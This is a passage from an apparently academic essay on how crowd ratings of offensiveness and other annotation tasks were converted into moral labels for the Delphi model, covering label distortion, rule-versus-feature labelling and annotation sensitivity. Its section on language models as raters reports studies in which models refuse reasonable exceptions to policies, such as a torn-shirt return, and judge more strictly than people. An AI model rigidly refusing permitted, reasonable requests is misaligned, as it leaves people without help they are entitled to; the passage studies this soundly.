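Crowd labels always contain mistakes, and models cope with many of them. An error rate of 15% might be tolerable if the errors are random, especially in a large dataset.

Imagine that the raters do answer the moral question, but a computer fault reverses 15% of their answers at random. For some kind of post, let *w* be the probability that raters call it wrong. The probability that the recorded label is "wrong" is then

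0.85*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) = 0.15 + 0.7*w*.

This is above one half exactly when *w* is above one half. With enough examples, a model that picks the more probable label will pick the one the raters would have picked, even though 15% of its training labels are false. The fault distorts the overall rate (31% would come out as about 37%), but anyone who knows how often the fault occurs can calculate the true rate.

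The 120 posts that were offensive but not wrong will mostly be of a few kinds. Perhaps 50 are sexual jokes between willing adults, 40 are friendly swearing and 30 quote abuse to condemn it. If raters mark nearly all friendly swearing as offensive, nearly every such post will be labelled "wrong", leaving too few correct labels to outweigh the mistakes. Ten times as much data would not fix this, because it would contain 400 such posts, mislabelled in the same way.

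To put this more exactly, let *r* be the probability that raters mark this kind of post as offensive. A model trained on the converted labels estimates *r*, and a developer who reads its output as a moral judgement wants *w*. The total error is

estimate − *w* = (estimate − *r*) + (*r* − *w*).

The first part comes from limited data, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. If *r* is 0.9, the typical sampling error is about 0.03 with 100 examples and 0.003 with 10,000. The second part doesn't depend on the number of examples. If only one rater in five thinks friendly swearing is wrong, adding more posts makes the model more confident in the wrong answer but leaves the gap at 0.7.

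Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi's accuracy rose from 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data to 93.2% with all of it. This is good evidence that more data helps Delphi predict the labels in the Norm Bank. But for the SBIC items, the labels used to measure accuracy came from the same conversion, so the result cannot show whether the second part of the error got smaller.

### What can be said for the ratings

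Offensiveness is still relevant to morality. Upsetting people for no good reason is usually bad, so a post's offensiveness is a reason not to post it, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. In the invented example, a post chosen at random has a 31% chance of being wrong. Learning that it is offensive raises the chance to 70%, and learning that it isn't lowers it to 5%. Calling every post acceptable would produce 310 mistakes, more than twice as many as the converted labels do. If the real figures are similar, the ratings are useful evidence, but converting them into moral labels wrongly treats a 70% chance as a certainty.

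There is also evidence that judgements of offensiveness are linked to moral values. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) treat deciding what is offensive as itself a moral judgement about where acceptable language ends. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments on a five-point scale and to fill in a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care (not hurting others), purity (avoiding degradation of body or spirit), loyalty and respect for authority. People who scored higher on care than others in their country tended to find the comments more offensive. The same was true of purity, to a lesser degree.

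The link is real but weak. Each extra point on the 1-to-5 care scale went with a rise of 0.14 points in offensiveness, and each extra point for purity with a rise of 0.05. Of the six concerns, only care and purity helped to explain why ratings differed between regions of the world. Ratings of offence may therefore reflect some moral concerns much better than others, which would fit the examples of polite wrongdoing, where the fault is often dishonesty or a broken promise. Davani and colleagues didn't ask whether it was wrong to post the comments, so their results can't show how often judgements of offensiveness and wrongness match. They also asked people how offensive a comment was, which invites a personal reaction more than SBIC's question about "anyone" does, so SBIC's labels could well reflect moral concerns less.

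The best practical argument for using SBIC is that a model trained without such data might be worse at judging prejudice. The Norm Bank's other sources are mostly about everyday life, and a model trained on examples of rude neighbours and broken promises may classify a politely phrased slur on women's abilities as acceptable. Avoiding that could justify some errors about crude jokes.

The published evidence for this is suggestive at best. Delphi was a better starting point for a hate speech detector than two other models, and some of that advantage may come from SBIC. After further training on 400 examples from a benchmark, Delphi scored 82.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hate and false alarms, against 78.7 for Unicorn and 79.1 for T5-11B. But spotting hateful language is close to what SBIC's makers collected it for. A gain from SBIC on this task would confirm that the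 ratings are good for their original purpose, and achieving it doesn't require relabelling posts as bad acts.

A second result comes from an improved model, Delphi+. Jiang and colleagues took about 78,000 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid annotators to correct the answers. They then tested both models on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them and Delphi+ with 0.7%. This suggests that well-chosen data can reduce prejudice in a model. But the annotators were correcting moral judgements, so their labels were very close to the target claim. The result supports collecting more data about prejudice, but gives no particular reason to derive that data from ratings of offence.

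### A test that would settle it

A research team could measure how often "could offend someone" and "wrong to post" coincide by asking the same raters both questions about a random sample of SBIC posts and about ordinary posts from sites not chosen for their offensiveness. The team should ask the questions some days apart, and ask half the raters the moral one first, so that people don't just repeat their earlier answers. For a random half of the posts, the team could also describe the speaker and the audience, to see how many verdicts change.

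The study would have to report results separately for each kind of post. An overall match of 85% could hide a category, such as friendly swearing or reclaimed slurs, in which most converted labels are wrong. About 400 posts of each kind would be enough to estimate each rate to within five percentage points, so eight kinds would need about 3,200 posts, far fewer than SBIC contains. If the raters judged that nearly all offensive posts of every kind were wrong to post, and that hardly any inoffensive ones were, the conversion would be sound as a record of what these raters think.

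To test the practical argument, the team would train three versions of the same model (one without SBIC, one with the converted labels and one with the direct answers) and compare them on new remarks that raters had judged for wrongness, including polite prejudice and harmless vulgarity. The results would support the developers' choice if the converted labels helped the model judge polite prejudice without making it much harsher about harmless vulgarity. If the direct answers did clearly better on both, the only remaining reason to convert would be to save the cost of asking raters directly.

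## Asking about a feature and asking about a broken rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, came close to asking both questions about the same material, although they did not use SBIC. They asked some people whether an item had certain features, and others whether the same item broke a rule against those features. People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than to say that it had a forbidden feature. One would expect the answers to match, since a large dog, for example, breaks a rule against large dogs.

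This is an easy test for label conversion. The rules mentioned only the features, so whether a rule was broken followed logically from the answers about the features. With SBIC, the developers also had to decide for themselves that offensive posts are bad.

### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four codes after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code forbids three features, and having any one of them breaks the code. The researchers avoided features that depend on someone's intentions or require specialist knowledge, but kept some that people could reasonably disagree about, such as whether a dog is large.

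| Code | Items | Forbidden features | Average gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points | About 10 points |
| School meals | Photos of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |
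| Dogs in an apartment building | Photos of dogs | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Short texts | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points | About 10 points |

Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, and nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code.

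In the *factual labelling* condition, raters answered yes or no to three questions about features and never saw the code. The researchers then derived each rater's verdict. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the verdict is

V = max(F₁, F₂, F₃),

so a rater who marked a dog only as badly groomed counted as having found a violation. In the *rule labelling* condition, raters read the code, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. The gap in the table is the percentage of factual raters whose answers amounted to a violation, minus the percentage of rule raters who said there was one.

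The average gap is better evidence than the absolute gap, which leaves out the direction of each difference and is therefore inflated by chance. If 20% of people would call an item a violation under either condition, two samples of 20 raters will still differ by about 10 points on average. The absolute gaps for clothing and comments could therefore be mostly due to chance. Chance differences in opposite directions cancel in the average gap over 2,000 items. The average gap was positive for all four codes, and for each code the probability of such a result without a real difference was below 1 in 10,000.

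Balagopalan and colleagues also tested the items one at a time. They found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the factual raters had dissented. For comments the figure was only 3.5%, which a test with a 5% error rate could produce by chance. The comments still show a slight lean across many items, but it is too small for the test to detect reliably in a single item. For an item that divides people evenly, the test needs a difference of about six raters out of 20, and the average gap of under 8 points is less than two raters.

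How the researchers derived violations also affects the size of the gaps. Suppose factual raters have a 20% chance of reporting each feature, rule raters have a 15% chance, and the three features are independent. The chance of reporting at least one feature, and so of a derived violation, is then 1 − 0.8³ = 49% for factual raters and 1 − 0.85³ = 39% for rule raters. A gap of five percentage points on each feature becomes a gap of ten on the verdict. But this can't fully explain the gaps, because the rule raters also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the factual raters did. Delphi's developers combined labels in a similar way when they counted a post as bad if it was offensive *or* lewd.

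### What happened to the models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested every model on new items with rule labels. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate under all four codes and more often classed acceptable items as violations (false positives).

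The researchers found that switching from rule labels to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as replacing 20% to 40% of the training labels with noise, or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger model, improved accuracy by 2.12% when both learned from factual labels, while keeping ALBERT and giving it rule labels improved accuracy by 5.54%. However, the comment models varied a lot between training runs, and the advantage of rule labels was not statistically significant in every test.

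The comparison with noise probably makes factual labels look better than they are. Their errors mostly lean towards "violation", so a larger dataset would not average them out as it would random noise. The false positives would also affect particular people, such as the owner of a dog that most raters would have let in.

The researchers tested on rule labels, so they treated people's verdicts as the right answers. That makes sense for a system meant to decide as people would, but someone who thinks the raters were too soft could prefer the stricter model. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. The results therefore show that factual labels predict people's verdicts badly, not that those verdicts were correct.

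### Why people might be more lenient

In Zewe's MIT News article *Study*, Balagopalan says that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises. But the researchers ran several checks that make some explanations unlikely.

Rule raters knew more about the setting than raters who were asked factual questions, which might have explained the gap between their answers. "High skin exposure", for example, may mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. The researchers therefore gave another group the factual questions with some context, such as that the aim was to find out whether meals were "healthy and wholesome". The gap remained, and for meals and dogs the context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

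The order of the questions could matter too. In a study by Simon and Mahan, jurors were less likely to convict if they first had to estimate how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. Other psychologists have found that people adjust their view of the facts to fit a verdict they are forming. Rule raters gave their verdict first, so they might have denied seeing a feature to stay consistent. But when Balagopalan and colleagues reversed the order for a sample of items, the verdicts did not change significantly. The verdicts also did not change significantly when raters were asked whether an item complied with the code, so the negative word "violation" doesn't seem to have influenced them. These checks covered only part of the data and could have missed a small effect.

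The difference may come from who was in each group, since the researchers recruited the two groups in separate batches. It remained when they controlled for demographics, but their demographic data was incomplete. Some raters may also have misread the codes as requiring all three features for a violation, but this wouldn't explain why rule raters reported fewer features, because they would still have marked the ones they saw.

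Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when a verdict is at stake, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone. A little decision theory makes the idea precise. Suppose a rater believes with probability *p* that a skirt counts as short. Wrongly saying "yes" has cost *a*, and wrongly saying "no" has cost *b*. Saying "yes" has the lower expected cost when

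(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which is the same as *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a rater says "yes" whenever *p* is above one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad, she says "yes" only when *p* is above two thirds. Her answer therefore changes only when *p* is between those thresholds, which fits the finding that disputed items usually showed more differences. The explanation fits less well with another result: the gap was small for clothing, where the photo shows a person to accuse, and large for meals, where it is less obvious who would suffer. Raters may have been thinking of a child who goes without lunch, but nobody asked them whether they were.

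People may also be thinking about what a rule is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people short stories about rules. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to stop unruly pets from disturbing the customers. In one story, a blind man brings in a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. In another, a customer brings in a badly behaved monkey, which goes against the purpose but not the wording. Both the wording and the purpose affected whether people said someone had broken the rule.

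A rater who reads the apartment code could similarly forgive a large dog that looks placid. The check on context doesn't rule this out, because raters who know a rule's purpose can't use that knowledge when asked only whether the dog is large. Considering a rule's purpose can also make people stricter, as with the monkey, but Balagopalan and colleagues chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so their data contain few such cases.

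Both explanations seem plausible, and both could be true. Researchers could separate them by keeping the code the same and varying the penalty. If people became more lenient when a violation meant eviction instead of a friendly reminder, the harm of a false accusation would be part of the reason.

### Small changes to the task

A gap of a few points need not reflect a deep difference between judging facts and judging rules, because small changes in a labelling task can have effects of that size. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone had the same definitions, and only the arrangement of the questions varied.

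| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

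The highest and lowest figures differ by 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 points for hate speech. Putting both questions on one screen gave the lowest rates, perhaps because it takes the fewest clicks to finish. Kern and colleagues suspect this arrangement is also the most common. They cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

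These differences carried over into models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT on the labels from each of the five arrangements. For offensive language, the version trained on the one-screen labels was the least accurate on a test set that combined all five. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others.

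What raters are told beforehand also affects their ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters prompted to draw on lived experience with 44 who were not. The prompted raters gave higher harm ratings on average, 3.12 against 2.78. Sap, Card and colleagues had seen ratings shift the other way when they told annotators a tweet's dialect.

For forum comments, the average gap between factual and rule labels was under 8 points, about as much as rearranging the screens can produce. The two conditions also differed in layout, since rule raters had an extra question to answer. The gaps for meals and dogs are harder to explain by layout, as they are two or three times the size of the layout effects. The smaller gap still matters, because a developer who reuses labels gets the effects of the layout and the question together and usually cannot separate them.

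### Inviting opinions or enforcing guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a different distinction, using terms that are easy to confuse with those of Balagopalan and colleagues. They call labelling *descriptive* if it encourages raters to give their own views, and *prescriptive* if it asks them to set those views aside and apply one standard from written guidelines. A sociologist who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels in this sense, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object that many datasets take neither approach, so their labels neither survey opinion properly nor follow a consistent standard.

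They illustrated the difference with 200 tweets, all of which had split an earlier set of annotators two to one. Three groups of 20 people labelled them as hateful or not:

- One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of raters agreed 73.9% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which one reads like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.20.
- Another group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. Agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78.
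- A control group got the same question with only a short definition. Agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15.

Detailed guidelines made people far more consistent, but a short definition did not. This suggests that the raters in the experiment on codes, whose rules were also only a few lines long, still had to rely heavily on their own sense of what counts as large or obscene. High agreement shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't make the labels morally right, because whoever wrote the guidelines set the standard.

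| Question | What it asks for | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally find this post hateful? | The rater's own view | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this post meet these detailed criteria for hate speech? | Use of a written standard | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this comment contain obscene language? | Whether a feature is present | Depends on the instructions | Descriptive |
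| Does this comment break the forum's code? | A verdict under a rule | Probably prescriptive | Normative |

Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of the other team's paradigms are descriptive by their own definition, because raters assess what a post is like, not whether it violates a policy. That seems debatable for the prescriptive paradigm, since checking a post against a list of criteria is a lot like checking it against a code. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses "descriptive" differently, for questions about what is likely to happen rather than what should happen. A rater's recorded answer to any question in the table also supports a descriptive claim in the philosophical sense, namely that she gave that answer.

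SBIC's question about whether a post could offend anyone doesn't fit either paradigm well. Röttger and colleagues told their first group to disregard whether other people would find a post hateful, whereas SBIC asked workers to consider other people's reactions. SBIC also didn't give workers a detailed standard to enforce. Two workers who gave different answers may have had the same opinion of a post but guessed differently about how others would react.

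### How far the result reaches

Much like the factual raters, SBIC's workers reported features of a post, and somebody else later applied a rule those workers had never seen. If the result of Balagopalan and colleagues carries over, the workers would have called fewer posts bad than are marked bad in the converted labels.

It is hard to say how many fewer violations there would be. The forum comments are the closest match, because two of the three forbidden features, obscene language and negative remarks about groups, are typical reasons for finding a post offensive. Suppose factual labels put 45% of comments in violation and rule labels put 38%. About one violation in six would then come from how the researchers asked the question. The proportion could well be higher for SBIC, because its "anyone" wording sets such a low bar. But the experiment may overstate the gap for ordinary material,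 since the researchers picked items that arguably had a forbidden feature.

The codes were also written down, unlike most moral standards. People who judge by an unwritten standard can make exceptions they think are fair, which might make them more lenient still. But they can also object to things that no list mentions, such as a polite lie, which would make them stricter than the feature labels. The experiment couldn't detect this added strictness, because its codes forbade nothing beyond the listed features. It is therefore risky to assume that converted moral labels always err towards condemnation, or to correct them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

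Judging that something breaks a rule also differs from judging that it is morally wrong. A rater can say that a T-shirt with a band's logo breaks a school's dress code and see nothing wrong with wearing one. Others may think the rule itself is unfair. Rule labels would show what raters think the code forbids, but researchers would still need to ask them whether breaking it is wrong.

All the raters came from one crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers told Zewe they wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. Lawyers would be especially interesting because they are trained to separate findings of fact from verdicts.

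### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, so it matters whether the models show the same gap. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models instead of people, but several studies have looked at related questions.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* under 12 versions of the task. They kept the definitions the same and varied details such as the order of the questions and whether the model labelled tweets singly or in batches of six. A model's labels were very consistent when it repeated the same version (median kappa 0.91) but less consistent between versions (0.76). The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and version.

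The models' labels did not always shift in the same direction as people's. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together instead of separately lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about 6 points but raised the models' rate by about 2.7. It is therefore unclear whether people's leniency about rules carries over to models.

There is some evidence that models are stricter than people about rules. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models six situations in which following a policy to the letter could seem unreasonable. In one, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, but the shop only accepts returns in their original condition. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, but the models usually refused. In another, a friend asks for flour that costs no more than $10, and the price is $10.01. Almost all people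 (92.3%) would buy it, but the models almost always refused. People became stricter as the breach grew, while the models mostly refused whatever its size.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones may be no more flexible. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that 19 of 22 models preferred the rule-following action when a dilemma came without extra context, and that most developers' newer releases leaned further towards the rule. Most of the models moved towards breaking the rule when the dilemma included details about consequences, emotions or relationships.

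Deciding what to do under a policy is different from deciding whether someone has broken it. Someone who buys the flour for $10.01 can still agree that she went over the limit. Nunes and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether someone broke a rule closely match people's. The models' judgements depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, even for stories written after the models' training data ended. So models may understand rules much as people do and still be less likely to make an exception.

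*The Culture Within* (2026) reports a comparison closer to rule labelling, in which two language models and three human annotators judged whether 65 responses fitted a documented social norm. The models and annotators had the same information and the same choice of labels. The annotators said "yes" 59.0% of the time, and the two models 48.6% and 49.5%. When a model and an annotator disagreed, the model was stricter about 86% of the time. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds more generally, a team that replaces human raters with a model could lose much of their leniency, even if it asks directly about the rule.

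None of these studies tests the same model on both a feature and a rule that forbids it, so they can't show whether models' answers also differ between the two. A team could check this cheaply by giving a current model the 2,000 forum comments with each set of instructions and comparing its answers with those of the 20 raters per condition.

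## Blame verdicts, rules of thumb and preferences read as moral judgements

SBIC supplied fewer than 2% of the items in the Norm Bank. Nearly all the others came from datasets about right and wrong, so their labels were much closer to moral judgements than SBIC's ratings of offence were. But workers on these datasets had done quite different tasks, such as writing a rule, inventing a bad deed or picking the worse of two acts, so Delphi's developers had to convert those answers too.

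### The other source questions

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, showed workers one-sentence situations, such as "not wanting to do household chores", and asked for one to five rules of thumb that each situation brought to mind. Each rule had to judge an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". For *Moral Stories* (2020), workers each wrote a short story around one of these rules, with one act that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a test of how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. The Norm Bank takes only the test's short, clear-cut scenarios about everyday conduct.

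In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) paired everyday acts at random and asked workers which was less ethical. They also collected verdicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was in the wrong. Lourie and colleagues trained models on those verdicts, but Delphi's developers left them out.

| Source | What people did | Conversion | Likely distortion |
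|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote a rule about a situation | The rule counts as true, and the same rule with its judgement reversed counts as false | A disputed rule looks settled |
| Moral Stories | Wrote one act that follows a norm and one that breaks it | The acts become "good" and "bad" | The label records what the writer had to produce |
| ETHICS | Supplied clear-cut cases of acceptable and unacceptable conduct | The cases become "good" and "bad" | Contested cases are missing, and merely acceptable acts look good |
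| Scruples, paired acts | Chose the less ethical act | The other act becomes "more acceptable" | Both acts may be fine, or both wrong |
| Scruples, Reddit verdicts | Said who was at fault in a quarrel | Not in the Norm Bank; elsewhere, a verdict on the author can become a verdict on the act | Less blame looks like no blame |

### Making false statements out of rules

Delphi also answers yes or no to moral statements, so it needs examples of statements to reject. Because Social Chemistry contains only rules that somebody was willing to write down, Jiang and colleagues used partly automatic methods to reverse the judgement in each rule. "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and Delphi learned to reply "no, it is kind".

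The Norm Bank has 477,514 statements in this yes/no format. A model that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time, which suggests that about half of the statements, roughly 239,000, are reversed. No worker was asked to reject any of these reversed statements, and there are more than eight times as many of them as there are items from SBIC.

Most of these reversals are harmless, since hardly anyone thinks it rude to protect people's feelings. They cause trouble where people disagree. In one Social Chemistry situation, someone wants to uninvite a friend from a wedding after the friend insulted the marriage. Under one of its rules, it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from somebody who is no longer a friend, and under another, it is tacky to uninvite people. A program that reverses the second rule produces something close to the first and marks it as false. Forbes and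 colleagues expected such conflicts and wanted them in the data, because they see rules of thumb as showing a situation from several points of view.

Another team also reversed rules, in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), after observing that the rules for most situations support only one side. They replaced the judgement words with their opposites to obtain the other side, then used both versions to explain how particular Reddit users judge. They treated the reversed rules, which in the Norm Bank are mistakes for Delphi to correct, as opinions that somebody might hold.

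Jiang and colleagues describe the yes/no label as showing whether society in general agrees with a statement, but the label comes from a rule that one worker wrote. Social Chemistry also includes workers' estimates of what portion of people would agree with each rule, on a scale from under 1% to over 90%, which is closer to what the label is meant to show. The guidelines give "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a rule that about half of people would accept. These estimates aren't among the fields that Jiang and colleagues list as taken from Social Chemistry. A worker's guess about public opinion is not a survey, but it could have kept the most disputed rules from becoming plain yeses and noes.

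### A second worker's reading of the first

More than half of the Norm Bank consists of actions taken from Social Chemistry's rules, each classed as good, bad or discretionary. Forbes and colleagues told the workers who chose the class to transcribe the judgement in the rule and not to give their own. Usually a different worker had written the rule, so the label "bad" means that one worker read another worker's rule as calling the action bad.

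This instruction was sensible because it preserves unpopular opinions, and workers who disagreed with a rule could show it by giving a low estimate of how many people share the judgement. But once the estimate is dropped, a worker who thought a rule was nonsense has helped to label it as true.

The middle of the scale has a different problem. Forbes and colleagues gave workers five options, from "very bad" to "very good", and called the middle one "Expected / OK", with wearing clothes and showing up to work on time as examples. The conversion seems to turn this option into Delphi's discretionary class, since Delphi puts cleaning a toilet bowl there with the verdict "it's expected". But employers who expect people to arrive on time don't leave it to their discretion. The class therefore combines things people may do with things they are supposed to do, which a moral adviser would need to tell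 apart.

Jiang and colleagues also attached the original situations to many of the actions, to teach Delphi about context. In one of their examples, changing plans for a good reason has the verdict "It's okay", and the verdict stays the same after they add that somebody is annoyed by sudden changes of plan. Nobody seems to have judged the action and the situation together. The workers who wrote the rules were told to make them general enough to apply beyond the situation, so the verdict will often still hold. Where it doesn't, the example trains Delphi to ignore a detail that matters.

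### When the label comes before the text

Annotators usually judge a text that already exists. In *Moral Stories*, workers instead started with a norm and wrote an act to break it, and the act was labelled "bad" because that was the assignment. This makes the labels very consistent, but their accuracy depends on how well the writer followed the instructions. A writer can fail to break the norm, or can write an act that breaks it only in the context of the rest of the story.

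The instructions use tipping as an example. If the norm is about leaving tips, the character's intention should be something like paying for a meal, which gives her the chance to tip or not. A worker might then write "Ana pays the exact amount on the bill and leaves" as the immoral act. The label makes sense to anyone who accepts the norm and knows that Ana is in a restaurant. But the Norm Bank leaves out the norm, and for some acts it leaves out the situation too. Without either, Delphi learns that paying the exact amount on a bill and leaving is bad.

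Jiang and colleagues print six forms of a Moral Stories act: alone, with the situation, and with the situation and intention, each as a description and as a question. If both acts in every story appear in all six forms, each story makes 12 items. The 144,000 items would then come from 12,000 stories, and a third of the items would show the act alone.

The "good" acts have a milder version of the same fault. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a man who has failed a test goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. Their written verdict is "It's fine", which seems right, but the act's class is "good" because the stories have only moral and immoral acts.

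ETHICS also has only two classes. One of its converted items, "I used the food with permission", has the verdict "It's good", although most people would call that merely acceptable. The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test knowledge of widespread judgements, and they deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

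That choice suits the test well, but it limits what a model can learn about disagreement. Suppose a researcher shows each scenario to ten people and keeps it only if all ten agree. A scenario that divides the public 95 to 5 has about a 60% chance of being kept (0.95¹⁰), while one that divides it 60 to 40 has about a 0.6% chance. Even if the researcher asks the right question and records the answers faithfully, a model trained on the remaining scenarios will get almost no examples where a confident answer is unwarranted. The actual filter for ETHICS may have been less strict, but any filter for agreement removes contested scenarios more often than uncontested ones.

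### Worse than what?

The paired acts in Scruples went through the simplest conversion. Workers chose the less ethical of two acts, and Jiang and colleagues reversed the answer to get the more acceptable one. The reversal is hard to fault as logic, since if lying to one's parents is less ethical than going to bed early, then going to bed early is more acceptable.

A comparison shows which of two acts people judge to be worse, but not whether either is wrong. Lourie and colleagues print a randomly chosen pair in which one act is telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library, and the other is putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library act as less ethical. Perhaps they were right, but few people would call either act unethical. In another pair, both acts might be cruel, including the one labelled "more acceptable".

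Workers also had to choose even when they saw no difference. If five people pick at random between two equally innocent acts, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time, which looks like a clear majority. Delphi's developers treat comparison as a side task and don't intend people to use Delphi for it, so these labels have little practical effect.

The Reddit verdicts are also comparisons, but between people. Someone posts a story about a conflict, and commenters say whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody is in the wrong, or say that they need more information. Lourie and colleagues extracted 626,714 such verdicts on 32,766 stories. In the development set, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8% the author, 4.8% everybody and 8.9% nobody.

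The verdict "the other person is wrong" assigns blame in one particular story, and should not be read as "what the author did was fine". In a story headed "Closing the door in a salespersons face?", all seven voters blamed the salesperson. The heading sounds rude, but the story is milder. The man could see from the uniform and flyers that the visitor was selling insurance, already had a policy he liked, and said "Sorry, not interested" before he shut the door. The voters were judging this man on this occasion, as he described it. A developer who attached their verdict to the heading alone would teach a model that people may shut doors in salespeople's faces.

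Fault in a quarrel is also relative. If a woman shouts at a neighbour for poisoning her dog, every voter will side with her, because what the neighbour did was much worse. They may still think she shouldn't have shouted in front of his children. They can vote that everyone is wrong, but that would suggest she and the neighbour are about equally to blame, which they don't believe.

Talat and colleagues point out that "Am I the Asshole" makes up all or much of three of the Norm Bank's sources. This is true of the subject matter, though the forum accounts for 30,000 of the 104,000 situations in Social Chemistry. Delphi learned about conflicts taken from the forum, but the judgements came from paid workers who hadn't read the stories, not from the forum's votes. For Social Chemistry, Forbes and colleagues took only the headings, and the workers on the Scruples pairs saw short phrases drawn from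 headings.

### Soy milk, empty lawns and the word "should"

In all of these sources, people judge whether something is good, bad, acceptable or wrong, but they use those words for much besides morality. Talat and colleagues object that the data behind Delphi mix several kinds of judgement. Their best-known example is "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", for which Delphi outputs "It's bad". Drinking it would be bad for the person, but it doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Delphi also outputs "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which reflects a religious rule, and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant, which reflects medical advice. Talat and colleagues add a political example, cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag.

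Jiang and colleagues' tables contain more examples. Delphi outputs "you shouldn't" for mowing the lawn when there's no grass, and puts it in the same negative class as stealing a neighbour's mower. It labels mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous". It also outputs "you shouldn't" for driving a friend to the airport without a licence, which is mainly a legal matter.

These outputs from Delphi can't prove what was in its training data, but Social Chemistry's guidelines support the objection directly. Forbes and colleagues had workers sort the rules into morality or ethics, social norms, advice, and a category called "it is what it is". Their example of advice is "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes", and their example of the last category is "It is nice to be tall". They created the categories to separate the rules they most wanted from the others, but used all of the rules in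 their own experiments and suggested that later users might filter them. Filtering by these categories, which were already in the dataset, would have answered much of the objection, but Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter.

Talat and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "should". Linguists hold that a sentence with "should" is incomplete until we know which considerations the speaker has in mind, and speakers usually leave these unstated. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require. A student who wants to go to the beach, hopes to pass the exam and has a teacher who never checks homework could truthfully get three different answers.

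Talat and colleagues say that only one of these readings, the one about rules, could be an ethical question. Even that reading covers both moral and non-moral rules, since a school's rules can require homework that no moral rule requires. Other common verbs are also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues turned many descriptions into questions beginning with "can" or "should", and "Can I change plans?" could be a request for permission or a question about whether the tickets are refundable.

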